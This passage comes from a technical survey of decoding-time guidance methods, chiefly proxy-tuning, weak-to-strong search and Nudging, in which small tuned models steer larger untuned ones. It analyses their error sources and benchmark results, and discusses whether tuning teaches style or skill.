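The factuality scores are noisy. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The human labels may have been the less accurate ones, since Mitchell and colleagues sided with GPT-4 in 77% of the thirty disagreements they examined. The Llama-1 comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the base model had 65 billion parameters and the largest Vicuna had 33 billion.

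A further experiment tested whether users could adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining anything. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B only to be helpful and another only to be harmless, then mixed the two implicit rewards:

$$r_\lambda=\lambda\,r_{\text{help}}+(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{safe}}$$

If the helpful training doubled a token's probability and the harmless training halved it, an equal mixture would leave it unchanged. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1, the answers moved smoothly from the safest to the most helpful. Applying the same mixtures to the 70B base model improved the trade-off, giving more helpful answers for a given rate of harmful ones. So preferences learned at 7B had roughly their intended effect on a model ten times larger. Mitchell and colleagues did not compare the result with a 70B model tuned on the same preferences, so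 we can't say how much of the benefit of direct tuning the mixtures captured.

### Does tuning teach style or skill?

The case for guidance depends on the idea that tuning mostly changes a model's style. If tuning also teaches skills, a large model may learn more from it than a small one, and the small model will have less to pass on.

This idea, known as the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, comes from LIMA, a 2023 project that got good results from tuning on only 1,000 examples. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the untuned model ranked each token that the chat model chose. The chat model's token was the untuned model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its first three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Here"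 and "sorry", concentrated near the start of the answer. The two models mostly agreed on names and facts. Lin and colleagues also found that a fixed prompt with a few example answers could make an untuned Llama-2-70B perform as well as the chat version or better.

However, a few tokens can matter a great deal. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison for a version of Qwen2.5-32B that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Given everything the trained model had written so far, the untuned model predicted its next token 95.2% of the time. Yet the trained model solved 81.3% of the competition-style problems in MATH500, while the untuned model solved 68.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder contest, the scores were 27.6% and 3.3%. At that rate of agreement, the models differ on about 24 tokens in a 500-token solution,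 and one of those may be the word "check" that leads the model to find a mistake. A habit of checking could count as either a style or a skill, depending partly on how the terms are defined.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) make the main case against the hypothesis. They tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 general chat examples and, separately, on 1,000 arithmetic problems. The chat version solved 14.7% of the GSM test problems, and the arithmetic version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared these answers side by side, it rated the chat version's answer better in 84.4% of cases and the arithmetic version's better in 0.24%.

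This matters for the Llama-2 results because AlpacaFarm also relies on a GPT-4 judge. The gap between 97% on AlpacaFarm and 53% on arithmetic may exist partly because good style raises scores from the judge but not on the arithmetic test.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Larger models improved faster with more data, which counts against the first premise. If the same examples teach a 70B model more than a 7B one, the difference between the tuned and untuned 7B models will miss some of what the 70B model would have learned.

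In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of tuning is style. They trained only the last layer of untuned Llama-2 models to imitate the chat versions. That layer turns the network's internal state into logits, so changing it can alter the choice of words but not the earlier processing. The change eliminated harmful and toxic answers as completely as full tuning did, but on average it recovered only 58% of the improvement in arithmetic and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA. On one problem, the modified model set out all the steps correctly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

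Chen and colleagues then transferred this shallow part between sizes by fitting a fixed logit adjustment on the 7B pair and applying it to Llama-2-13B. The rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 80% to zero, matching the 13B chat model. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, closing 40% of the gap to the chat model's 32.4%. Liu and colleagues closed 77% of that gap by running the 7B pair alongside the 13B model at every token. So a guide that runs at every token seems to pass on some reasoning as well as style, though less than direct tuning provides.

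Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose defining it by the length of the shortest program that brings a given pretrained model to a given score, counting any data or extra parameters the program contains. For the 32B version of Olmo3, an open model family, 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) were enough to reach 72.2% on GSM. The pretrained models they tested started between 2.6% and 29.6%. They count this as support for the hypothesis. In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, they argue that the last few points on a task can require a great deal of information even if most of the performance requires little. They also criticise the last-layer method of Chen and colleagues, which in their tests produced neither short programs nor high scores.

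Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own results, though, leave open the possibility that post-training teaches new skills. Nothing they tried got the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, above 58.4% on GSM, but its developers' post-training took it to 82.8%. They point out that this post-training included the GSM training problems, and a better way of adapting the pretrained model may exist. Applying their results to guidance is also difficult because each of their programs adapts one particular model. A change that takes few bits to describe for a 7B model could still be the wrong change for a 70B one.

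Some evidence suggests that what tuning adds depends on model size. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave models eight worked examples in the prompt and counted a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts succeeded. The untuned Llama-3-70B solved 95.4% of the GSM problems, and its tuned version solved 91.5%. On Math-500, by contrast, tuning raised a 3B Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. Allowing twenty attempts can hide differences in reliability, but the large model apparently needed little beyond examples of the format, while the small one still had much to gain from tuning. A tuning difference taken from the small model would then include corrections that the large model does not need.

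On balance, the hypothesis describes refusals and tone well but reasoning only partly. It also fits the chat models of 2023 better than later ones, whose developers devoted much more of their post-training to mathematics and code. An early sign of this change is that the Llama 3 guide solved more arithmetic problems alone than with the 70B base model.

### Newer models

The Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models in these experiments all date from 2023. Later replications focus on reasoning, with small models that have learned to write long solutions, check them and backtrack when they find a mistake.

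Ouyang and colleagues applied the same formula to Qwen2.5, a family from 2024, using small models trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the 32B base model on six sets of mathematics problems, with small pairs of three sizes:

| Small pair | Average gap closed by the guide alone | Average gap closed by the guided 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | 65% | 85% |
| 7B | 30% | 63% |
| 1.5B | | 27% |

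The figures for the guides alone and for the 1.5B pair are derived from the scores Ouyang and colleagues report. Their printed rate for the 1.5B pair on the Minerva benchmark does not match those scores. The 1.5B result is probably too low, because the prompt in the experiment differed from the one used to train that guide.

These results are better than you would expect from the Llama-2 average. With both the 7B and the 14B pair, the guided model beat its guide on all six benchmarks, and the large model contributed much more than it had in the chat experiments. The benefit shrinks as the pair gets smaller, and it varies by benchmark. The 14B pair closed 95% of the gap on MATH500 but only 62% on the AIME, where direct training had made the most difference.

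Ouyang and colleagues also tested the first premise directly. They took solutions written by the directly trained 32B model, computed the tuning difference at each token for pairs of several sizes, and used cosine similarity to measure how closely these differences pointed in the same direction. Guidance closed more of the gap when the differences were more similar, as the error formula predicts, although the comparison covers only a handful of pairs. Cosine similarity also ignores the strength of the change, so it would not detect a guide that favours the right tokens in the right order but has become far too confident, as in the example of the wrong city.

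The method also helped Llama-3.1-70B, whose GSM score rose from 56.1% to 82.2% with an 8B pair. Its MATH500 score rose less, from 26.2% to 33.1%. Ouyang and colleagues had no directly trained 70B model for comparison, so they could not measure how much of the gap the method closed. They add that the small model's training included problems from these two sets, which may have inflated the gains.

A much smaller guide gives a less encouraging result. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model that had learned from the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The combination outscored either model alone on all six benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science and code. It closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, a version of the large model tuned on 1,000 examples, but only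 30% of the gap to a version tuned on 800,000. The second comparison is fairer, because that version and the guide both learned from DeepSeek-R1. On code, the combination closed 21% of this gap, scoring 54.1% against 75.4% for the directly tuned model.

*ProxyThinker* (2025) extends the approach to models that reason about images, again on the premise that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the base model already has. Zhang and colleagues' results on text models suggest that this premise is only partly true, or that a 1.5B model is too small to learn the behaviour in a form that suits a 32B model. Neither they nor Ouyang and colleagues measured helpfulness or refusals, so comparisons with direct tuning on those qualities still come mainly from 2023 models.

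## Judging single tokens and judging whole answers

Guidance could choose the wrong tokens even if tuning gave the small and large models identical preferences between finished answers. The derivation behind guidance compares whole answers, but a model has to pick each token before the rest of the answer exists.

### What rescaling at every token leaves out

The exact version of guidance rescales probabilities over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible sequences for the next ten tokens alone, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the next token at each step instead.

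This shortcut changes the result. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the exact rule for a single token:

$$p^*(y_t\,|\,y_{<t})\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(y_t\,|\,y_{<t})\times V_{\text{base}}(y_{\le t})$$

$V_{\text{base}}$ is the average weight of the answers we would get if the base model finished the answer many times after the candidate token. Each answer's weight is the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ from the formula for ideal tuning. The value of a token therefore depends on what the base model would write after it.

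An ideally tuned guide follows the same rule, but with the small untuned model's continuations. At each token, the ratio of its tuned to untuned probability is proportional to $V_{\text{small}}$. Logit-offset guidance therefore uses $V_{\text{small}}$ where the rule requires $V_{\text{base}}$.

In a made-up example, an answer begins with token *a* or *b*, and both untuned models give each a probability of 0.5. After *a*, the answer can end well, with a weight of 4, or badly, with a weight of 1. After *b*, the weight is always 2.

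| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good ending after *a* | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average weight after *a* | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 |
| Average weight after *b* | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of *a* after direct tuning | 3.4 / 5.4 = 63% | 1.3 / 3.3 = 39% |

Both models start from even odds, so guidance makes the large model choose *a* 63% of the time, as the small model does, when it should do so only 39% of the time. The models agree completely about which answers are better and differ only in how they would continue.

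The error is all in the first token. Once the large model has written *a*, guidance gives the good ending a probability of 31%, just as direct tuning would, but the model can no longer switch to *b*. The large model produces the worst answer, *a* with the bad ending, 45% of the time without guidance, 44% with guidance and 27% after direct tuning. Lowering the guidance strength doesn't solve this, because the probability of *a* stays above 50% at any positive setting.

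Something similar could happen with a dangerous request. A small model that begins with "Sure" may write something vague and harmless because it doesn't know the chemistry, so tuning it would do little to discourage that word, even though a large model that begins the same way may give working instructions. The opposite error is also plausible, since tuning may steer a small model away from a method it usually gets wrong but the large model would carry out correctly. If we swap the two models' chances of reaching the good ending, the guided model chooses *a* 39% of the time, while a directly tuned one would choose it 63% of the time.

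The error disappears if both models would continue the same way, or if the value of a token does not depend on what follows. Tone and format come close to this, but the first step of a proof usually doesn't.

### How errors build up

Small errors in the estimated values can add up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, where the goal is to avoid c. The correct method picks a and b equally often. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the method picks the letter a 52.4% of the time. This bias would be hard to notice in a string of ten letters. In a string of 10,000, it gives about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many.

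In their analysis, the resulting error grows at least as fast as the square root of the answer's length until it reaches its maximum. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives a bound that grows with length in the same way, for a method that needs less compute and adds the same corrections to the logits at every step. The ideal correction depends on the text so far, and the penalty for ignoring this can double when the answer is four times as long.

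Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors do not build up in this way if the estimated values are *consistent*, meaning they are the exact values for some other goal. The small pair's values are consistent with the small model's continuations but not necessarily with the large model's. In the example above, the small pair's value for *a* is 3.4, while the large model's endings after *a* average 1.3.

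Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compare the two ways of combining probabilities using GPT-2, a small model. To find people who are both physicists and authors, they multiplied the probabilities GPT-2 gave after the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Doing this token by token put too much weight on "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave more weight to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they scored 200 completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with this check, compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

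Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several drafts at once and gives each a running weight. Rescaling at a token divides by a sum, and the method keeps that information by multiplying the draft's weight by the sum. It periodically copies drafts with high weights and drops drafts with low ones. In the two-token example, the products for the large model's two endings after *a* add up to 0.38, and the sum after *b* is 1. Weighting the drafts by these sums lowers the share that begin with *a* from 63% to 39%, the same share as direct tuning. Chan and colleagues found that using more drafts could improve results, but they combined whole models and prompts, not the difference between a tuned and an untuned model.

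Rohatgi and colleagues instead let the method erase tokens. At each step it can add a token or delete the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. They prove that if the scores for finished answers are exact and the errors in the estimates for partial answers are limited, the distribution of finished answers can be made as close to the correct one as desired. A small pair supplies a score for any finished answer, so the method could in principle be used for guidance. But the number of steps grows at least with the square of the answer's length, so a 500-token answer could take hundreds of thousands of steps. They tested it on short tasks, such as completing strings of brackets and writing test cases for Python functions.

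### Rare tokens

The enormous ratios that can arise for rare tokens may even let such a token win outright. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.001, the guide gives it 0.01 and the small untuned model gives it 0.000001. Its weight before rescaling is

$$0.001\times\frac{0.01}{0.000001}=10$$

An ordinary token that all three models give a probability of 0.5 has a weight of only 0.5. If these two tokens were the only candidates, the rare one would be chosen 95% of the time, although no model gives it more than a 1% chance.

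This result depends mostly on the smallest of the three probabilities. If the small untuned model had given the token a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the token's weight would have been 0.1. Both probabilities are close to zero, and pretraining does little to make such small estimates accurate. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), which also chooses tokens by a tuned-minus-untuned score, reports that the score can override an obvious continuation.

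The filter that Mitchell and colleagues tried would leave the rare token with only the guide's probability, cutting its weight from 10 to 0.01. But it also removes the base model's help when the guide gives the right answer a low probability, which is when that help matters most. This may be why the filter did little to reduce factual errors. Helpfulness barely changed either, staying between 66.8 and 67.2 at every setting.

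Another option is to lower the guidance strength, which is an exponent on the ratio between the guide and the small untuned model. For the rare token, that ratio is 10,000. Half strength reduces it to 100 and the token's weight to 0.1, while double strength raises the weight to 100,000. But half strength also weakens the useful changes, as in the city example. The best setting depends on what the guide is meant to transfer. In image generation, Xie and colleagues find that moderate strength is enough for rewards that depend on broad features of the picture, while those that depend on fine detail need more.

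### Scoring unfinished answers

A reward model, which scores answers, can replace the pair of small models. A 2024 method called ARGS adds the reward model's score to the base model's log-probability for each candidate token. But ARGS needs scores for unfinished answers, and developers usually train reward models on comparisons between finished ones.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a reward model only on finished answers does not constrain the scores it gives unfinished ones. For example, a model that scored every unfinished answer as zero and every finished answer correctly would fit the training data perfectly, but its guidance would have no effect until the last token.

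Real reward models are probably not this bad, but their scores for partial text can still do harm. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied ARGS to Qwen3-1.7B and rated the results with another reward model. The average rating rose from −6.47 to −3.51 on 100 harmful requests but fell from 1.81 to −9.57 on 100 general instructions. A model they trained to score partial answers raised the two ratings to 16.25 and 5.53. The rating model came from the same series as the one that supplied the training scores, so it may share some of that model's biases.

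Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on the beginnings of answers. They label the first ten tokens of the answer people preferred as better than the first ten of the other, and do the same for other lengths. They show that with enough data, the score reflects how likely a beginning is to lead to the preferred answer, even though two answers may begin almost identically. But that likelihood comes from the answers in the training data, not from what the base model would write next, so the problem in the two-token example remains.

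The improved token-level method worked well on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of ARGS 73% of the time, and the method's average reward was 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for a directly tuned model. On a broader set of instructions, though, generating ten complete answers and using the reward model to choose one worked much better. This approach scored 1.15, against 0.21 for the improved token-level method and 0.01 for ARGS.

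A tuned small model, by contrast, determines the score of every unfinished answer, because the probabilities it gives to whole answers fix the probability of every possible beginning. That score may still not suit the large model.

### Searching over passages

Zhou and colleagues use these partial scores to choose between passages instead of single tokens. They add up the tuning differences from the start of the answer to the current token. For an ideally tuned guide, the sum has a simple meaning:

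$$\log\frac{p_{\text{guide}}(y_{\le t})}{p_{\text{small}}(y_{\le t})}=\log V_{\text{small}}(y_{\le t})-\log V_{\text{small}}(\text{start})$$

The total therefore measures how much the answer's prospects have improved or worsened since it began, assuming the small model will finish it.

Weak-to-strong search has three settings: the number of drafts to keep, the number of continuations to sample from each, and the length of each continuation. The pair of small models chooses which drafts to keep and, at the end, which one becomes the answer. If continuations have unlimited length and there is only one round, the method is *best-of-N* sampling, which generates several complete answers and picks one. If each continuation is one token long and every possible token is a candidate, it is ordinary beam search. Continuations of intermediate length let the search drop a poor draft early, but only after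 the base model has written enough to show how the draft is developing.

This at least partly addresses both problems. A token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001 has less than a 2% chance of appearing at a given position in at least one of sixteen samples, so a faulty ratio can rarely promote it. In the two-token example, if each passage covers the whole answer, the small pair scores the ending that the large model actually wrote, so a draft that begins with *a* and ends badly scores lower than one that begins with *b*.

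Zhou and colleagues compared search with logit offsets on two tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts. They tuned their small GPT-2 guide on preferences generated by a separate reward model, then used the same reward model to score the results. Logit offsets did best on film reviews, but only after Zhou and colleagues tried several multipliers for the tuning difference and chose four, the largest. On summaries, search did much better than the other guidance methods and nearly matched direct tuning, even though most of the large models already summarised better than the small guide.

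They suggest that changing the tone of a review mostly means replacing single words, such as "hate" with "love", while a summary needs changes to longer stretches of text. The best settings fit this explanation. Short passages worked best for reviews, and passages of intermediate length worked best for summaries. Keeping only the best draft at each round also worked better for reviews, while keeping eight helped with summaries. The judge of the summaries matched human preferences 73.6% of the time.

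A harder test used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4-turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the win rate is adjusted so that longer answers do not gain an advantage. Here Zhou and colleagues steered models that their developers had already tuned. They used two 7B guides, Zephyr and Tulu, which had win rates of 13.20% and 9.46% by themselves. Some of the results, in percent, were:

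| Steered model and guide | Unguided | Logit offsets | Best-of-N | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Zephyr | 10.08 | 9.05 | 13.11 | 13.65 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Tulu | 10.08 | 10.07 | 11.60 | 13.16 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat, Zephyr | 16.18 | 15.54 | 17.57 | 19.10 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat, Tulu | 16.18 | 16.58 | 16.73 | 19.04 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Zephyr | 34.42 | n/a | 36.60 | 37.92 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Tulu | 34.42 | n/a | 35.96 | 39.09 |

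Search improved every model tested by 2.9 to 4.7 points. It even helped Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose unguided win rate was more than twice that of either guide, so a guide that generates worse answers can evidently still identify some of the better ones.

Logit offsets need a shared vocabulary, so they could be used only with the two Llama-2 models. Two of the four results fell between the scores of the guide and the steered model, one fell below both, and one was slightly above both. Best-of-N beat the unguided model in nine of ten cases, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' statement that it also mainly lands between the weak and strong models. With Zephyr as the guide, best-of-N achieved more than half of the gain that search did on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from judging whole answers, with a further gain from discarding weak drafts along the way.

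The ranking also depends somewhat on the judge. For Llama-2-70b-chat with Tulu, GPT-4-turbo rated search 2.5 points above logit offsets, but two reward models both rated logit offsets higher on the same answers. Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce the guides' training, so they had no directly tuned model for comparison. They also leave open whether search helps on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics.

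### Trusting a weak score too far

Search also selects more aggressively than tuning does. In the two-token example, the large model writes *a* with the good ending 5% of the time by itself and would do so 12% of the time after direct tuning. If it writes sixteen complete drafts and the small pair picks the best, the pair picks that answer 56% of the time. This helps if the scores are accurate, but selection favours overrated drafts as well as good ones. Suppose sixteen drafts are equally good and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The chosen draft's score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, compared with 1.0 for four drafts.

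*Over-optimisation* occurs when pushing a score higher makes the real quality worse. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) shows how the quality of the scorer affects this. With a single sample, Mistral-7B answered 63.0% of a set of high-school biology questions correctly. Beam search with a width of four, scored by how predictable the text was, lowered this to 59.7%. When the scorer was a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps, all three models in the study did best at a width of four. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that more drafts and shorter passages can lead to over-optimisation.

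The same thing happens when the score changes token probabilities directly. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applied ARGS to Qwen3-8B on a set of everyday conversations. The problem did not appear at low strength, but at higher strengths the reward model's score kept rising while GPT-4 preferred the answers less often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same early improvement and later decline in preference training and in methods that select among finished answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the decline is inevitable and proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing a setting below the point where it begins. A small guide's score is probably a rougher measure of quality than a large reward model's, so the decline may come sooner.

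Limiting the size of the reward helped Qwen3-8B. With the tightest cap, 2, GPT-4's preferences no longer fell at higher strengths. A similar cap on the tuning difference would largely fix the rare-token problem. The rare token's difference is the logarithm of 10,000, or 9.2. Capping it at 2 would reduce the ratio to 7.4 and the token's weight from 10 to 0.007. But the user wants some large differences. If tuning raised the probability of the first word of a refusal from 0.0001 to 0.9, a base model that also started at 0.0001 would still refuse less than one time in a thousand under the same cap.

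## Guiding only where the base model is unsure

Logit-offset guidance lets the guide influence every token, so it depends heavily on the third premise, that the guide is reliable wherever the method uses it. Nudging depends on it less, because the guide writes only where the base model is unsure. For this to work, the base model has to be unsure where tuning would change its output, and the guide has to produce the right tokens there.

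### The Nudging procedure

Fei and colleagues measure how sure the base model is by the probability of its most likely next token. At each step, the procedure is as follows:

1. If that probability reaches a fixed threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, the base model writes the token.
2. If it falls short, the guide reads the question and the answer so far, and drafts the next 16 tokens.
3. If the draft reaches a stop token, the whole draft joins the answer and generation ends.
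4. Otherwise only the first word of the draft joins the answer, and the base model takes over again.

The procedure looks ahead in step 2 because untuned models often finish an answer and then write another question instead of stopping. The guide can end the answer only when the procedure calls it, so a base model that is confident as it starts a new question will still continue. Two more rules limit repetition. If the base model writes more than 16 tokens that already appear in the answer, the procedure discards them and calls the guide. If the guide supplies the same word three times in a row, the procedure ends the answer.

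The guide supplies whole words because the base model could extend a single token into a different word. On arithmetic problems, the Llama-2 guide usually began with "Sure". When it supplied only that token, the base model would complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Fei and colleagues count everything up to the next space as one word, so the guide writes "Sure," with its comma and the base model can't extend it. Exchanging words also lets the two models use different tokenizers. Unlike proxy-tuning, the procedure needs no small untuned model.

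The Yo-Yo Ma example shows how nudging differs from logit offsets. The base model gives a year a probability of 0.60, the right city 0.30 and the wrong city 0.10. With a threshold of 0.4, it would write the year without calling the guide. With a threshold of 0.7, the guide would write its first choice, the wrong city. Nudging gets the right answer only if an earlier word has changed what can come next. If the answer so far is "He was born in the city of", a year no longer fits, so the base model's probability for the right city rises to 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. That is above both thresholds, so the base model writes the city itself. This also works with guide B, whose overconfidence made the logit offsets fail, because the base model chooses the city.

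### Where tuning changes the base model

To check that uncertainty marks the right places for guidance, Fei and colleagues had the tuned versions of Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b answer 200 questions from each of three sets: the GSM8K arithmetic problems, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and Just-Eval-Instruct, a collection of open-ended requests. They counted a token position as changed by tuning if the tuned model's first choice was outside the untuned model's top three.

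A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions that tuning changed, although only 11% of all positions fell below it. Tuning was therefore at least 32 times as likely to have changed a position below the threshold as one above it. For Llama-2-70b on arithmetic, the tuned and untuned versions disagreed more than 90% of the time when the untuned model's top probability was under 0.1.

This is good evidence, but the definition of a changed position leaves out many smaller changes. A position doesn't count if the tuned model picks a token that the untuned one ranked second or third, even though the text is different. When Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, 14.5% of tokens were of this kind and 7.8% were outside the top three. If the larger models behave similarly, the 80% figure applies to only about a third of the tokens on which the two versions differ. The study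 also measured uncertainty on answers that the tuned model had written, whereas in use the base model writes most of the text.

Fei and colleagues then checked whether a small guide would know what to write. They took the positions that tuning had changed and counted how often the large tuned model's first choice was among the top three choices of the smallest tuned model in its family:

| Tuned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | Just-Eval-Instruct |
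|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7b and 70b | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2, 2b and 27b | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo, 1b and 7b | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

Nudging uses the guide's first choice, so the guide would supply the same token less often than these figures suggest. The difference may not matter much when the choice is between "Sure" and "Great".

Later studies of reinforcement learning for mathematics differ on how well a model's uncertainty indicates where training changes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a model's uncertainty at a token and how far training moved that token's log-probability. The more uncertain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the most uncertain tenth for 70.3%. A guide that intervened on only that tenth would therefore miss around 30% of the change.

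*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found that the training method affects where a model's predictions change. It compared versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained with two reinforcement-learning methods, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL, which constrains training more than DAPO, left over 98% of positions almost unchanged, and the changes were mostly at positions where the base model was uncertain. DAPO left over 83% almost unchanged, but some of its changes reversed predictions that the base model had made confidently. Tuning on example answers changed far more positions than either method, though it concentrated the changes at uncertain positions more than DAPO did.

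Training could reverse a few of the base model's confident predictions and still leave a rank correlation of 0.95, because most tokens are confident and unchanged. Those few may still matter a good deal. The Qwen team recovered much of the gain from training by putting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, and the reverse substitution brought the trained model down to the base model's level. A threshold on uncertainty therefore probably suits instruction tuning better than some of the newer reasoning training, at least where that training has reversed confident predictions.

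Uncertainty still seems to be the best simple trigger. Hu and colleagues steered two small models with a *value model*, which scores unfinished answers. They compared steering random tokens, the first tokens of each answer, tokens picked out by the model's attention pattern, and tokens with high *entropy*, where the model spreads its probability widely over the options. Steering high-entropy tokens gave the best results across nearly the whole range of intervention rates. Steering the first tokens worked about as well on harmful requests when the rate was low, but did worse on general instructions. The best rates were between 20% and 80% of tokens, well above Nudging's usual 10%, although the value model only adjusts the probabilities while Nudging's guide replaces the word outright.

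Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens the base model is unsure about are unimportant, and that some it is confident about have large effects later in the answer. Other methods also intervene where the base model is unsure, but use a different kind of guidance. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for example, uses a reward model's gradients instead of the guide's words.

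### Results within one family

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on eleven benchmarks covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Guided | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b, 7b-chat | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b, 2b-it | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
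| OLMo-7b, 1b-it | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The guided models beat their guides by 9.5 to 15.4 points. These margins are more impressive than the gap closed, because the untuned models' poor scores inflate that figure. The OLMo pair did well even though its small and large tuned models agreed least in the token study, so a guide apparently doesn't have to choose the same words as the large tuned model.

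The clearest success is on a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7% of these and its guide 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, more than the directly tuned model's 82.0%. The large model could evidently do the task but needed the guide, which couldn't do it alone, to start the answer properly.

The comparisons with direct tuning depend on one or two unusual benchmarks. In one, the model has to say which way up a coin is after several people have each either flipped it or left it alone. The directly tuned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%, and Llama-2-70b-chat scored 38.3%, against 57.4% for the guided model. Without this benchmark, direct tuning leads for Llama-2 by 58.6% to 57.9%, and its lead for Gemma-2 grows from about four points to nearly eight. The OLMo result depends on a set of simple arithmetic problems on which the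 guided model scored 71.1% and the directly tuned one 32.8%. Without that set, direct tuning leads by two points.

Fei and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results, 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the others. This probably didn't inflate the scores much, because performance on the three benchmarks they checked was fairly steady between 0.2 and 0.5. In the Gemma-2 family, larger guides hardly improved the results, while larger base models improved them a lot, as one would expect if the guide mainly supplies opening words and transitions.

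On open-ended requests, GPT-4o rated the guided models about as highly as the directly tuned ones. A much simpler method, giving the untuned model a fixed prompt with three example answers and no guide, scored slightly higher than guiding for Llama-2 (4.39 to 4.24 out of 5) and Gemma-2 (4.45 to 4.41). But on the eleven benchmarks, the same prompt scored 10 to 25 points lower than Nudging.

#### The comparison with proxy-tuning

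Nudging also beat proxy-tuning on samples of 200 questions from each benchmark, by 58.0% to 53.2% for Llama-2, 70.9% to 61.2% for Gemma-2 and 42.0% to 36.3% for OLMo. However, to save computation, Fei and colleagues ran a reduced version of proxy-tuning that considered only tokens among the 100 most probable for all three models. This rules out any token that the small untuned model ranked below 100th, even if tuning made it the guide's first choice. Such tokens are among the most important for guidance to pass on. The shortcut also removes some rare tokens with unreliable ratios, which should help proxy-tuning, so its net effect is hard to predict.

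The margin between Nudging and proxy-tuning also varies a lot by task. With Gemma-2, proxy-tuning scored higher on all three arithmetic sets, and about half of Nudging's average lead comes from the last-letter puzzle alone, where Nudging scored 86.0% and proxy-tuning 25.3%.

The test set-up may affect the results more than the choice between proxy-tuning and Nudging. When Liu and colleagues guided Llama-2-70B with the 7B chat model, proxy-tuning solved 32.0% of the GSM problems. When Fei and colleagues tested proxy-tuning with the same models, it solved 42.5%, and Nudging solved 47.5%. The difference between the two proxy-tuning results is about twice the difference between the methods. Fei and colleagues told the models to walk through the reasoning steps, which may explain some of the difference between the proxy-tuning results.

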